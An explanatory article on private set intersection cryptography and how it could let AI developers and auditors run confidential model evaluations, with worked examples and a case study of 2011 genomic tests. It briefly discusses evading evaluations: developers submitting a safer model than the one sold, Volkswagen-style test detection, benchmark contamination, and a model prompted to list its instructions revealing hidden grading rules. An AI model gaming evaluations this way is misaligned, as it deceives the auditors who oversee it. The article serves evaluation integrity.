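# Private set protocols and the confidential testing of AI models

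## What do a developer and an auditor each need to keep secret?

Private set protocols are cryptographic procedures that let two parties learn which items their lists share, or only how many, without showing each other the lists. They are a branch of secure computation, a field that began in the early 1980s with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and that lets parties compute an agreed function of their secret inputs and learn only its output. In 2011 Pierre Baldi and colleagues used private set protocols to run genetic tests that disclose little beyond the outcome. Testing AI models poses a similar problem, because the developer holds a secret model, the auditor holds secret questions, and neither can produce the test result alone.

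Suppose an auditor has written prompts for 1,000 tasks that test how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, with a grading rule for each, and has published none of them. A developer has a closed model, which means customers can send it text and read its replies, but its weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) stay on the developer's machines. The auditor wants to know how many of the tasks the model can do.

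### What each side hides

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the auditor needs information that the developer wants to hide, and the developer needs information that the auditor wants to hide.

A developer needs to keep its model's weights secret, because they cost tens of millions of dollars to train when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and a thief could copy them like any other file. The architecture, training data and training methods are trade secrets too, and details of the model's safeguards would help people get round them. The auditor would like to see much of this. Without the training data, it is hard to tell whether a good answer reflects skill or is a near-copy of something the model was trained on. A version without safeguards would show the full extent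 of a dangerous ability. And unless the auditor can identify the exact version, the developer could submit one model for testing and sell another.

The auditor needs to keep its prompts and grading rules secret. In the running example, the prompts are themselves sensitive because a good set of tests for hacking ability is partly a hacking manual. A developer that knows the method could also use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an outside test is under way.

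The developer needs less from the auditor, only assurance that the auditor stays within the agreed bounds and protects whatever it learns. The easy way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, but this reveals the prompts. This conflict seems easier to resolve than the one over the weights, because the developer doesn't need the prompts themselves and might accept another form of assurance.

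Secrecy on the auditor's side can limit what an audit finds. After reading the report of an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring most of the same benefit and keep the auditor independent, though the auditor would have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows. Bad test items are a harder problem, because a developer cannot contest items it never sees. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise of hiding the questions and answer keys but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence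 that it does so. That seems right, though it would not catch a faulty answer key.

### What happens when test items leak

The auditor's main worry is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. This can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous collections of text that may include test items that have appeared on a website or in a log.

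The most direct recent evidence is in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 public benchmarks (standard test sets) and four base models (trained on raw text but not tuned as assistants). The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out more questions from the same test set with the correct answers, though none of this text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one case. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less.

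The 16.6-point drop is only a rough estimate of the inflation. ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them, which would make the estimate too high. The count also leaves out paraphrased leaks, which would make the estimate too low.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) contaminated models on purpose. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score. At around 100 copies it rose steeply, and with the most copies it reached the ceiling. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers eliminated the whole gain. That last result is limited evidence, because models of this size score close to zero on MATH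 without contamination and had little skill to build on. It is also unclear how the threshold of 100 copies carries over to frontier models. Larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text reduced the effect.

Frontier models retain test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the task for some items. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark.

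Grading rules can leak as well. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench asks for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was prompted to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges that the hidden grading script checks. The model might have learned the usual choral ranges from other training text, so a comparison with its predecessor is stronger evidence of a leak. In ordinary attempts, K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for Kimi K3.

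HumanEval, MATH and SWE-bench Verified were all public. The auditor's 1,000 prompts are worth more than those sets because no developer has seen them, but a single careless test may end that advantage by revealing them to a developer.

### The usual arrangements

Laws are also starting to provide for outside audits. Illinois will require large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of legal compliance and internal controls, which is not in itself a test of the model. In the EU, *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts.

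Most outside testers today send their prompts through the developer's application programming interface (API), the channel by which customers' software reaches the model. The developer reveals little more than the model's replies, but the auditor, as Truong and colleagues point out, sends the full test item with each call to a company that may log it. Some developers promise not to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as stating that external evaluations run with "zero-data-retention settings". Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify such a promise. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI evidently shared this doubt, since they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

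The European Commission has more power than a private auditor. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may require a developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. That turns the developer's promise not to log into a legal duty, but the Commission would still need a way to check that logging is off.

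If the developer instead hands over the weights, the auditor can run its prompts on its own machines without the developer seeing them. But the auditor then has a copy of the model, and so does anyone who breaks into its network. The same regulation lists weights among the things the Commission may ask for, and it binds appointed experts to confidentiality. An expert who leaks the weights can be punished, but the leak can't be undone. Where audits are voluntary, a developer that dislikes these terms can decline.

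A trusted intermediary can receive both secrets and report only the result, which exposes each side to the intermediary but not to the other. The US standards agency NIST has long done something similar in face recognition, testing vendors' algorithms on images it does not show them. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulty, since developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to agree that the intermediary is neutral. An organisation that held the weights of several frontier models and the best secret tests of them would also be an obvious target for spies. Secure hardware, which Google DeepMind tried in a 2026 pilot, is one way to reduce how much both sides must trust the intermediary.

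### The ideal of a trusted third party

Cryptographers also start from an intermediary, but an imaginary one, T, that nobody can bribe or break into. The developer gives T a secret input x, the weights. The auditor gives T a secret input y, the 1,000 prompts with their grading rules. T computes a function f that both sides agreed on beforehand and returns only the result, f(x, y). Here f runs the model on every prompt, grades the replies and counts the successes, so the result might be 712. In a private set protocol, x and y are lists, and f returns the items they share or just the number of them.

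Even in this ideal world, the parties learn slightly more than the answer. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025), a paper on checking a secret system against a secret specification, notes that both sides must know f and an upper limit on the length of the inputs. The developer would therefore have some idea of the test set's size, and the auditor would have some idea of the model's size.

A real protocol replaces T with messages that the two parties send each other. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) gives the standard cryptographers use to judge such a protocol. The protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in a real run than an attacker could do in the world with T. This standard covers the correctness of the result as well as privacy, because nobody can make T miscount. A definition that listed forbidden outcomes might leave something out.

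To make the comparison exact, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, use a simulator. Suppose the auditor keeps a record of every message it receives from the developer. The simulator is an algorithm that gets only what the auditor would have had in T's world, namely the prompts and the number 712, and it has to write a fake record. If no efficient algorithm A can tell the fake from the real one, the real messages taught the auditor nothing beyond the score, because the auditor could have produced their like without the developer. "Cannot tell" means that the difference

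Pr[A(real record) = 1] − Pr[A(fake record) = 1]

is negligible: as the security parameter κ grows, it shrinks faster than 1/p(κ) for any polynomial p. In practice κ is a number such as 128 or 256, and it governs how much computing an attacker would need to break the encryption.

That argument assumes a semi-honest party, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending malformed messages to learn something from the replies. Security against malicious parties requires that anything they achieve this way, they could also have achieved in the ideal world by giving T a different input. A common exception is that in a two-party protocol, the side that sees the result first can break off before the other gets it, and for some functions no protocol can prevent this. A developer that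 saw a bad score first would have a strong reason to break off, so the score should go to the auditor first, or to the auditor alone.

Semi-honest security protects the prompts from an employee who later reads the stored messages, or from a thief who steals them. It is less convincing against a company whose product launch depends on the score. Lindell also describes an intermediate standard, for covert parties, under which a party can cheat but has a known chance of being caught. For an audit with legal consequences, security against malicious parties seems the right target, though the covert standard might be acceptable where the penalty for cheating is heavy. Suitable protocols exist for any function f, even against malicious parties, but the proofs of this do not address how efficiently the protocols run.

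Protocols that don't use T rely on some older tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always the same for the same file. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or construct a different file with the same string. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check with a matching public key.

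T cannot check whether its inputs are truthful. In Lindell's example, two people want to find out which of them earns more, and one of them can enter the largest possible salary. A developer could likewise give T a safer model than the one it sells, and T would accurately grade the model it was given.

Even under the ideal, the output can reveal private information. Two people who compute the average of their salaries can each work out what the other earns, and an auditor who submitted the prompts one at a time would learn the model's result on each one.

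## How do two parties compare sets without showing them?

Comparing two lists is one of the simplest jobs for the imaginary intermediary T, and cryptographers have had protocols that do it without T since the 1980s. They call the two parties the client and the server, and usually only the client gets a result. In an audit, the client might be the auditor with its 1,000 prompts, and the server might be a developer with a list of its training documents.

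### Inputs and outputs

Write C for the client's set and S for the server's. Baldi, Baronio and colleagues (2011), in *Countering GATTACA*, define three protocols by their inputs and outputs:

- In private set intersection (PSI), the client puts in C and the server puts in S. The client learns C ∩ S, the items that appear in both.
- In PSI cardinality (PSI-CA), the inputs are the same, but the client learns only |C ∩ S|, the number of shared items.
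- In authorised PSI, the client also puts in a signature on each of its items from an authority that both sides trust. It learns the shared items that carry a valid signature, and an unsigned item can't match anything.

The server gets no output from any of them. In practice each side also learns the size of the other's set, or an upper limit if the other side pads its list with dummy items.

PSI can reveal much more than PSI-CA. *Fast and Private Computation of Cardinality of Set Intersection and Union*, by De Cristofaro, Gasti and Tsudik, gives the case of a server whose items are all on the client's list. The client would learn the server's entire list with PSI, but only the number of matches with PSI-CA. A count can still reveal a lot, though. If the auditor puts in 1,000 prompts and the count is 1,000, the auditor knows that all of them are on the developer's list.

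All three protocols find only exact matches, so two prompts that differ by a comma count as different items unless both sides first standardise their text in the same way.

### Why hashes alone are not enough

In the obvious method, the server hashes each of its items and sends the hashes to the client, which hashes its own items and looks for matching values. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so this seems to hide everything except the matches.

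*Information Sharing Across Private Databases* (Agrawal, Evfimievski and Srikant, 2003) explains why sending hashes in place of the items doesn't keep the server's set private. The client can hash any guess and check whether the result is among the server's hashes, even if the guess was never on its own list. When there are few possible items, the client can try them all. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash that many in well under a day. An entry in an answer key, such as "question 17: B", takes at most four guesses.

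Long, original prompts are much harder to guess. But if an auditor sent hashes of its prompts to a developer, the developer could keep them and later check any suspected test item against them without the auditor knowing. Mixing a shared secret into the hash would keep outsiders from guessing, but it wouldn't stop the other party, which needs the secret to hash its own items.

The client therefore needs the server's help with each item it tests, and the server has to give that help without seeing the item.

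### Counting matches by double masking

Agrawal and colleagues get this effect by raising numbers to secret powers. The two sides agree on a prime number p and a hash function H that turns every item into a number. All the arithmetic is modulo p, which means that after each step they keep only the remainder on division by p. The client picks a secret exponent a, and the server picks a secret exponent b. To count the shared items:

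1. The client sends H(c)^a for each of its items c.
2. The server raises each of these values to the power b, which gives H(c)^(ab). It sends them back in shuffled order, together with H(s)^b for each of its own items s, also shuffled.
3. The client raises each H(s)^b to the power a and counts how many of the results also appear among the values H(c)^(ab).

This works because the order of the two powers doesn't matter: (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. If the client and the server hold the same item, it ends up as the same number on both sides.

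In a small example, p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5. The client's three items hash to 2, 3 and 13, and the server's hash to 3, 13 and 6.

| | Hashes | After the owner's mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's items | 2, 3, 13 | 8, 4, 12 | 16, 12, 18 |
| Server's items | 3, 13, 6 | 13, 4, 2 | 12, 18, 8 |

The client's 3 becomes 4, because 3³ = 27 and 27 − 23 = 4. The server raises 4 to the fifth power and gets 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. The server's own 3 becomes 13 and then also 12. In the last column, 12 and 18 appear in both rows, so the count is 2.

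With numbers this small, either side could find the other's exponent by trying every possibility. A real protocol uses a much larger prime, for example one of 2,048 bits. Its security rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which implies that someone who sees x, x^b and y cannot feasibly tell y^b from a random number. The client's masked items look like random numbers to the server, so the simulator from the definition of security can fake the client's message by drawing numbers at random.

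H should produce only squares modulo p. Anyone can easily check whether a number is a square modulo p, and raising it to an odd exponent doesn't change the result, so other numbers would leak one bit about each item. Agrawal and colleagues also choose p so that (p − 1)/2 is prime. For p = 23, (p − 1)/2 is 11, and any exponent from 1 to 10 turns different squares into different squares, so masking never creates a false match.

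The parties must also hash the items before masking them, because otherwise the client could test for items it never submitted. If it submitted 2 and 3 unhashed, for example, it could multiply the replies 2^b and 3^b to get 6^b, and so test for item 6. After hashing, such a relation between items would hold only by coincidence, which is extremely unlikely with a large prime.

### What the shuffle hides

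If the server returned 16, 12 and 18 in the order in which the client sent its items, the client would see that its second and third items matched. That would be plain PSI, and Agrawal and colleagues' intersection protocol works this way: the server returns each doubly masked value paired with the masked value it came from. If the server returns the values in a different order, as 18, 16 and 12, the client still finds two matches but can't tell which of its items they belong to. To trace 12 back to the 4 it sent, the client would have to recognise 4^b, which it can't do under the Diffie–Hellman assumption.

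The server has to shuffle its own list for a similar reason. If the client knew the list was in alphabetical order, it could make a good guess at which item had matched from the position of the match.

De Cristofaro and colleagues' version of PSI-CA sends less data. The client can remove its mask with a second exponent that cancels the first. In the example, raising to the fourth power undoes raising to the third, so the returned 16 becomes 9, which is 2^5 modulo 23. The client no longer needs to do arithmetic on the server's items, so the server can send a short hash of each masked item instead of the full number. With a 2,048-bit prime, 128-bit hashes and a million server items, the server's list shrinks from 256 MB to 16 MB. Both sides also mix in a new random value for each run, so neither can tell whether the other has used the same list before.

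This protocol assumes semi-honest parties. A malicious server could reduce the count to zero by returning random numbers in place of the client's items, as a developer might if the count measured contamination. De Cristofaro and colleagues give a second version that detects this. The server must prove, without revealing b, that it raised the product of the client's values to a single exponent. The client then masks and shuffles the returned values once more, asks the server to remove b, and checks that the result matches its original list. This version takes two more rounds of messages and still assumes a semi-honest client. Like T, it can't stop a developer from leaving documents off its list.

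### Signed items

Masking stops the client from testing guesses after the run, but the client can still put guesses on its list. Baldi and colleagues note that a malicious client could pad its list to extract information from the server. Authorised PSI limits the client to items an authority has approved.

Their authority uses RSA, a common signature scheme. It publishes a large number N and an exponent e, and keeps a matching exponent d secret. Its signature on item c is σ = H(c)^d modulo N. Anyone can check the signature by raising σ to the power e modulo N, which gives back H(c).

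The server shouldn't see the signatures, since it could use them to test guesses about the client's items. One solution is to build the check into the masking. The client multiplies σ by g^r, where g is a public number and r is a fresh random exponent, and sends the product. The server raises it to the power eb. Since σ^e = H(c), the result is

(σ · g^r)^(eb) = H(c)^b · (g^(eb))^r.

The server also sends g^(eb). The client knows r, so it can divide out the second factor, leaving H(c)^b. It hashes this value and compares the result with the hashes of H(s)^b that the server sends for its own items. If the client made up the signature, σ^e is not H(c) and the item matches nothing, so the server never has to inspect signatures.

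Someone must still decide which items are acceptable, and here it is the authority, which has to see the items to sign them. If an auditor's prompts are secret, the authority is one more organisation that could leak them. De Cristofaro and colleagues also describe an authorised form of PSI-CA, in which the client learns only the number of matches among its signed items.

### Comparing ordered lists

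Sometimes the two parties want to compare lists position by position, such as their answers to the same questions. Private equality testing does this with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data. Baldi and colleagues use an additive type, in which multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and raising an encryption to the power r gives an encryption of r times the original number.

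For one pair of items, c and s, the client encrypts c with a key that only it can decrypt, and sends Enc(c). The server computes

(Enc(c) · Enc(−s))^r = Enc(r(c − s)),

where r is a random number, and sends this back. If c = s, the client decrypts it and finds zero. Otherwise it finds a random number, because r has scrambled the difference.

To compare whole lists, the server does this at every position, with a new r each time, and shuffles the replies before sending them. Suppose the client's list is 4, 7, 1, the server's is 4, 2, 1, and the arithmetic is modulo 11. The differences are 0, 5 and 0. If the server multiplies the 5 by 3, the result is 15, or 4 modulo 11. The client might then decrypt 0, 0, 4 and learn that two positions agree, but not which two.

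PSI-CA can do the same job if each side attaches the position number to every item, so that a 4 in first position can match only another 4 in first position. Private equality testing has no advantage when order doesn't matter, because the server would have to compare each of its items with each of the client's, which takes a trillion comparisons for two lists of a million items. Baldi and colleagues used both methods for paternity tests.

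### Faster protocols

Double masking is slow because it needs several exponentiations with very large numbers for each item. Most faster protocols keep the same basic idea but replace the exponentiation.

Two parties can compare sets using an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). The server holds a secret key k for a function F whose values look random to anyone without the key. The client learns F(k, c) for each of its own items c but not the key, and the server doesn't learn the client's items. The server then sends F(k, s) for each of its items s, which the client compares with its own results to find matches. Double masking is one example, in which the key is b and F(b, c) is H(c)^b, where H is a hash function.

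Cryptographers can also build an OPRF from oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver takes one. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. In a simple construction, the server creates two random strings for every bit of an item, one for 0 and one for 1. For each bit of its item, the client uses an oblivious transfer to get the matching string, then combines the strings into one value. The server holds all the strings, so it can compute the corresponding value for any item. This takes many transfers, but cryptographers can extend about a hundred slow transfers into millions using fast operations such as hashing.

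Recent protocols mostly use vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) outlines. The two sides first run a procedure that gives them related random numbers. The client gets two lists, A and C, and the server gets a list B and a single number Δ, such that C = ΔA + B. Neither side sees the other's numbers.

The client then packs its items into a list P. A public rule, Decode, reads a value out of P for any item x. For the client's own items that value is H(x), and for all others it is essentially random. The client sends P + A, in which the random numbers in A hide P. The server multiplies this by Δ and adds B, which gives C + ΔP. For each of its items x, it then computes

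Decode(C + ΔP, x) − Δ·H(x) = Decode(C, x) + Δ·(Decode(P, x) − H(x)).

If x is on the client's list, the last bracket is zero, leaving Decode(C, x), which the client can compute. If x isn't on the list, the result depends on Δ, which the client doesn't know. The server sends a hash of each result, and the client looks for matches.

The two approaches have much in common. *Just-in-Time-OPRFs and a Modular Framework for Fast Private Set Intersection* (Bellare, Ranjan and Riepel, 2026) uses one new kind of OPRF to derive PSI from either oblivious transfer or VOLE. It also gives explicit bounds on how much security each version provides in practice, and these bounds differ.

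### Passing matches into a further computation

In the protocols described so far, the client learns the matches or their number, but circuit-based PSI reveals neither. For each possible match, it gives the two sides secret shares of a bit q, which is 1 if the items match and 0 if they don't. One side gets q₀ and the other gets q₁. Each share looks random on its own, but the two together reveal q, because they are equal if q is 0 and different if q is 1.

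The parties can feed these shares into a general secure computation and reveal only its result. The result could be the number of matching items, a sum of values attached to them (as in Google's Private Join and Compute), or a yes or no. For example, a contamination check could reveal only whether more than 1% of the test items had matched.

To avoid comparing every item with every other, the client sorts its items into bins, with at most one item in each. Ling and colleagues use about 1.27 times as many bins as the client has items, and three hash functions that give each item three possible bins. The client puts each item into one of its three bins and moves items around when two collide. The server puts a copy of each of its items into all three. If both parties have an item, their copies are then sure to share a bin, and the final computation needs only one comparison per bin.

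### Running times at a million items

Ling and colleagues ran several established protocols on a laptop, with 2^20 items (about 1.05 million) on each side. They tested them over a fast local network and over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which is closer to what an auditor and a developer in different cities might have.

| Protocol | Adversary | Local network | 100 Mbit/s | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
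| PSI from oblivious transfer | Semi-honest | 2.6 s | 11.5 s | 114 MB |
| PSI from VOLE | Semi-honest | 1.03 s | 3.7 s | 32 MB |
| PSI from VOLE | Malicious | 1.09 s | 4.1 s | 37 MB |
| PSI-CA with public-key operations | Semi-honest | 67.4 s | 73.2 s | 71 MB |
| Circuit-based PSI from VOLE | Semi-honest | 16.8 s | 25.6 s | 115 MB |

The length of the items hardly matters because each side hashes them first. With 16.8 million items on each side, the semi-honest VOLE protocol took 22.1 seconds on the local network and sent 491 MB.

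For plain PSI, protecting against malicious parties adds only about 6% to the running time on the local network. But according to Ling and colleagues, Han and colleagues showed in 2024 that a malicious client can pack more items into P than it has declared, and so test more guesses than it should. Han and colleagues also proposed a countermeasure, but even the standard definition for these protocols lets a malicious client test somewhat more items than an honest one. Ling and colleagues offer a new protocol that took 0.74 seconds in the semi-honest setting, but the older protocols seem a better guide for now because cryptographers have had longer to look for flaws in them.

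The protocols that reveal less took longer in these tests, as the last two rows show, though this may be changing for PSI-CA. *PSOs as fast as PSI* (Kwag, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 seconds on a local network, with 120 to 138 MB of traffic, for a group of set operations that includes counting. This is up to 13 times faster than the best earlier PSI-CA protocols. Earlier protocols of this type assume semi-honest parties, and it's safest to assume the new figure does too. Circuit-based PSI is still slow when it has to be secure against malicious parties. Ling and colleagues know of only one such protocol, which runs almost 20 times slower than an earlier semi-honest one, and they call it impractical.

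An auditor's list would usually be much shorter than a developer's. Chielle and Maniatakos (2025) note that general protocols tend to do worse than specialised ones when the sets differ greatly in size. Ling and colleagues tested this with 1,024 items on the client's side and 16.8 million on the server's. On a local network, Chielle and Maniatakos's protocol took 4.2 seconds and sent 34 MB, while an older specialised protocol took 5.8 seconds and sent 4 MB. Neither time includes one-time advance preparation. Ling and colleagues' general protocol was faster on the local network, at 1.3 seconds, but it sent 256 MB and took much longer than the other two on slower connections.

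Double masking is still competitive when both lists are short. *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* (Rosulek and Trieu, 2021) presents a version that is secure against malicious parties. For sets of 500 items or fewer, this version needed less time and less traffic than any other PSI protocol known at the time.

More than two parties can also compare sets, for instance when several auditors want to know which test items they all have. In *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), each party held about 262,000 items. As the number of parties grew, the running time rose from 0.80 to 1.38 seconds with semi-honest parties, and from 2.01 to 4.53 seconds with malicious ones.

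## How did Baldi and colleagues test genomes, and what did each side learn?

In 2011, Baldi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used private set protocols for three genetic tests. The paternity test compares two people's genomes, the drug test checks whether a drug suits a patient's genome, and the compatibility test checks whether a couple could pass on an inherited disease. The drug test most resembles an AI audit, because the patient has a large secret genome and the drug company has a short secret list of things to look for in it.

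A human genome can be written as a string of about 3 billion letters, each A, C, G or T. The tests assume that each person has a digital copy of their own genome. Baldi and colleagues turn the string into a set by pairing each letter with its position, so an item might read "G at position 238". They need the positions because a mutation often involves only a few letters, and a string that short appears at millions of places in a genome. Searching only the relevant gene would avoid this problem, but it would also reveal what the test was for.

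### Paternity: 25 lengths instead of 3 billion letters

Any two people share about 99.5% of the letters in their genomes, and a parent and child share more. The simplest paternity test therefore runs PSI-CA, which reveals only the number of shared items, on both whole genomes. The result is positive if the share of matching letters is well above 99.5%. Baldi and colleagues estimated that this would take each side 4.5 days of preparation and another 4.5 days online. The client has to wait for the server's replies, so a single test would last about ten days.

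Geneticists told Baldi and colleagues that a well-chosen 1% of the genome gives about the same accuracy as the whole. Using only that 1% cut the online work to 67 minutes per side, which is still slow for a test with a yes-or-no answer.

The final version copies a laboratory method, restriction fragment length polymorphism (RFLP) analysis. Certain enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short pattern occurs. The enzyme PstI, for example, cuts CTGCAG before the last G. People's DNA differs, so the cuts fall in different places and produce fragments of different lengths. The laboratory uses markers, known sequences that each occur at only one place in the genome, to pick out a few fragments, and then compares their lengths. Some laboratories use 25 markers and report a positive result if fewer than two fragments differ. The estimated accuracy is 99.999%.

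The software does the same with text:

1. Each person's computer cuts the genome wherever an enzyme's pattern occurs.
2. It keeps the 25 fragments that contain a marker and discards the rest.
3. It records each fragment as a marker and a length, such as "marker 7, 1,842 letters".
4. The two sides run PSI-CA on their 25 records, and the client compares the number of matches with the threshold.

Cutting a genome took 74 seconds on a 2011 processor, and each person has to do it only once.

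| What the two sides compare | Items per side | Online time per side | Data sent by client | Data sent by server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome (estimate) | 3 billion | 4.5 days | 358 GB | 414 GB |
| 1% of the genome | 30 million | 67 minutes | 3.57 GB | 4.14 GB |
| 25 marked fragments | 25 | 3.4 ms | 3 KB | 3.5 KB |

The cryptography averaged about 0.13 milliseconds per item in all three rows, so the whole speedup came from shortening the list by a factor of 120 million.

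Comparing the lengths of fragments is less sensitive to misread letters than comparing their full text, which the computer also has. If the two sides compared hashes of the text, one misread letter would turn a match into a mismatch, whereas it affects the length only if it falls in a marker or in a pattern where the enzyme cuts. Fragments that happen to have the same length don't cause false matches, because the marker is part of the record.

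The accuracy figure comes from laboratories. Baldi and colleagues argue that it also applies to their software because the software follows the same procedure, but their experiments measured time and data, not accuracy. They also describe a version that compares 52 single letters at which people commonly differ. It takes about as much time and data as a test with 50 fragments. Laboratories were already moving to this method, though courts did not yet accept it.

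### Drugs: a fingerprint signed by the regulator

Some drugs are dangerous for people with particular mutations. About 1 patient in 300 has a disorder of the TPMT gene and needs only 6 to 10% of the standard dose of thiopurines, which doctors prescribe for childhood leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The full dose can kill these patients. A drug company could give patients a program that checks for such mutations, but it may regard the list of DNA letters to check, called the drug's fingerprint, as a trade secret. Patients may not want to give the company their genomes.

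Baldi and colleagues use authorised PSI, in which only items signed by a trusted authority can match. Here the drug regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, approves the fingerprint after successful clinical trials and signs each letter and position in it. The patient, as the server, masks the items of the genome in advance and publishes the masked list. The company, as the client, then runs the protocol with its signed fingerprint and learns which of the signed letters the patient has.

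The online part takes milliseconds. The fingerprint for a mutation that makes people extremely sensitive to the HIV drug abacavir has two items, because the mutation can occur on either of a person's two copies of the chromosome. That test took each side 0.82 milliseconds. The tpmt fingerprint has six items and took 2.46 milliseconds.

The patient's preparation took 206 minutes, even though the list contained only the roughly 1% of letters that differ from a public reference genome. This shortcut suits fingerprints made up of mutations, because the list omits letters that match the reference.

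The paper reports that the patient sends 4.14 GB of data, which seems too high. The protocol sends a short hash for each item, and 30 million hashes of 20 bytes come to 0.6 GB. *GenoDroid*, a 2012 follow-up by De Cristofaro, Faber and colleagues that moved the tests to phones, also uses 20-byte hashes and gives a total of 60 GB for a whole genome.

### Couples: looking for a shared mutation

People have two copies of most genes. In a recessive disease, one faulty copy usually does little harm, but a child who inherits a faulty copy from each parent falls ill. If both partners carry the mutation for beta-thalassaemia, a blood disorder, each child has a 25% chance of the severe form, which often causes death before age twenty. Someone who knows they are a carrier may want to find out whether a partner is one too, without revealing the disease.

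For this test, Baldi and colleagues use plain PSI. The client enters the mutations that cause the disease, and the server enters a genome, again reduced to its differences from the reference. The client learns which of those mutations the genome contains. Roberts syndrome, a growth disorder, has 26 known mutations in one gene, or 52 items counting both copies of the gene. The test took 7.26 milliseconds per side after 67 minutes of preparation by the server. Beta-thalassaemia has over 250 mutations, or about 500 items, and its test took 70 milliseconds. At 128 bytes per item, the client sends about 6.5 KB for Roberts syndrome and 62.5 KB for beta-thalassaemia; these two sizes seem to be swapped in the paper's table.

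Baldi and colleagues chose PSI because some diseases depend on particular combinations of letters, so the client has to see which ones matched. When a disease requires the whole fingerprint, they prefer PSI-CA, which reveals less if the result is negative. PSI-CA might also be enough for their two examples. Any one of the listed mutations makes someone a carrier, so a count above zero would answer the couple's question.

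### Do the tests reveal only the result?

UC Irvine's *Gene genie*, an article about the phone version, claims that each side "learns only the outcome". The three protocols reveal somewhat different things.

| Test | Client | Server | Client learns | Server learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternity | One of the two people | The other person | How many of the 25 lengths match | Nothing new |
| Drug | Drug company | Patient | Which signed letters the patient has | Length of the fingerprint |
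| Compatibility | Partner with a list of mutations | Partner with a genome | Which listed mutations the other has | Length of the list |

The paternity client needs only a yes or a no but gets the number of shared fragments, from 0 to 25. The phone version shows users only whether they are father and child, though the client's phone has the number. De Cristofaro and colleagues consider the number harmless even when the test is negative. That seems too confident, because close relatives share more fragments than strangers do. A middling number could suggest, for instance, that a man who isn't the father is the uncle.

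A positive result reveals even more. If all 25 lengths match, the client knows the server's whole list and can use it to test the server against other people. Baldi and colleagues chose PSI-CA over PSI to prevent such reuse, but PSI-CA can't prevent it when nearly all the lengths match. Circuit-based PSI could output only whether the count passes the threshold. This would hide intermediate counts, but a positive result would still reveal that at least 24 of the 25 lengths match.

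In the drug test, the company learns the result and the patient learns nothing. In the ideal test De Cristofaro and colleagues describe, the patient learns the outcome and the company learns nothing about the genome, but their own protocol also gives the tester the outcome. The company learns from mismatches too, since a missing item means the patient doesn't have that mutation. When the test has only two or six items, the company learns little more than the result. In the beta-thalassaemia test, which has 500 items, the client learns exactly which mutation the partner carries, and the partner's relatives may carry it as well.

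The length of a fingerprint can also identify the test, since a list of 500 items suggests a different disease from a list of 52. De Cristofaro, Faber and Tsudik (2013) addressed this problem in *Secure genomic testing with size- and position-hiding private substring matching*. Padding every fingerprint to 500 items with dummies would hide its length and add only about 70 milliseconds per run. But in plain PSI the server can't tell a dummy from a real item, so a dishonest client could use the extra places to look for something else.

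### Harvesting the other side's genome

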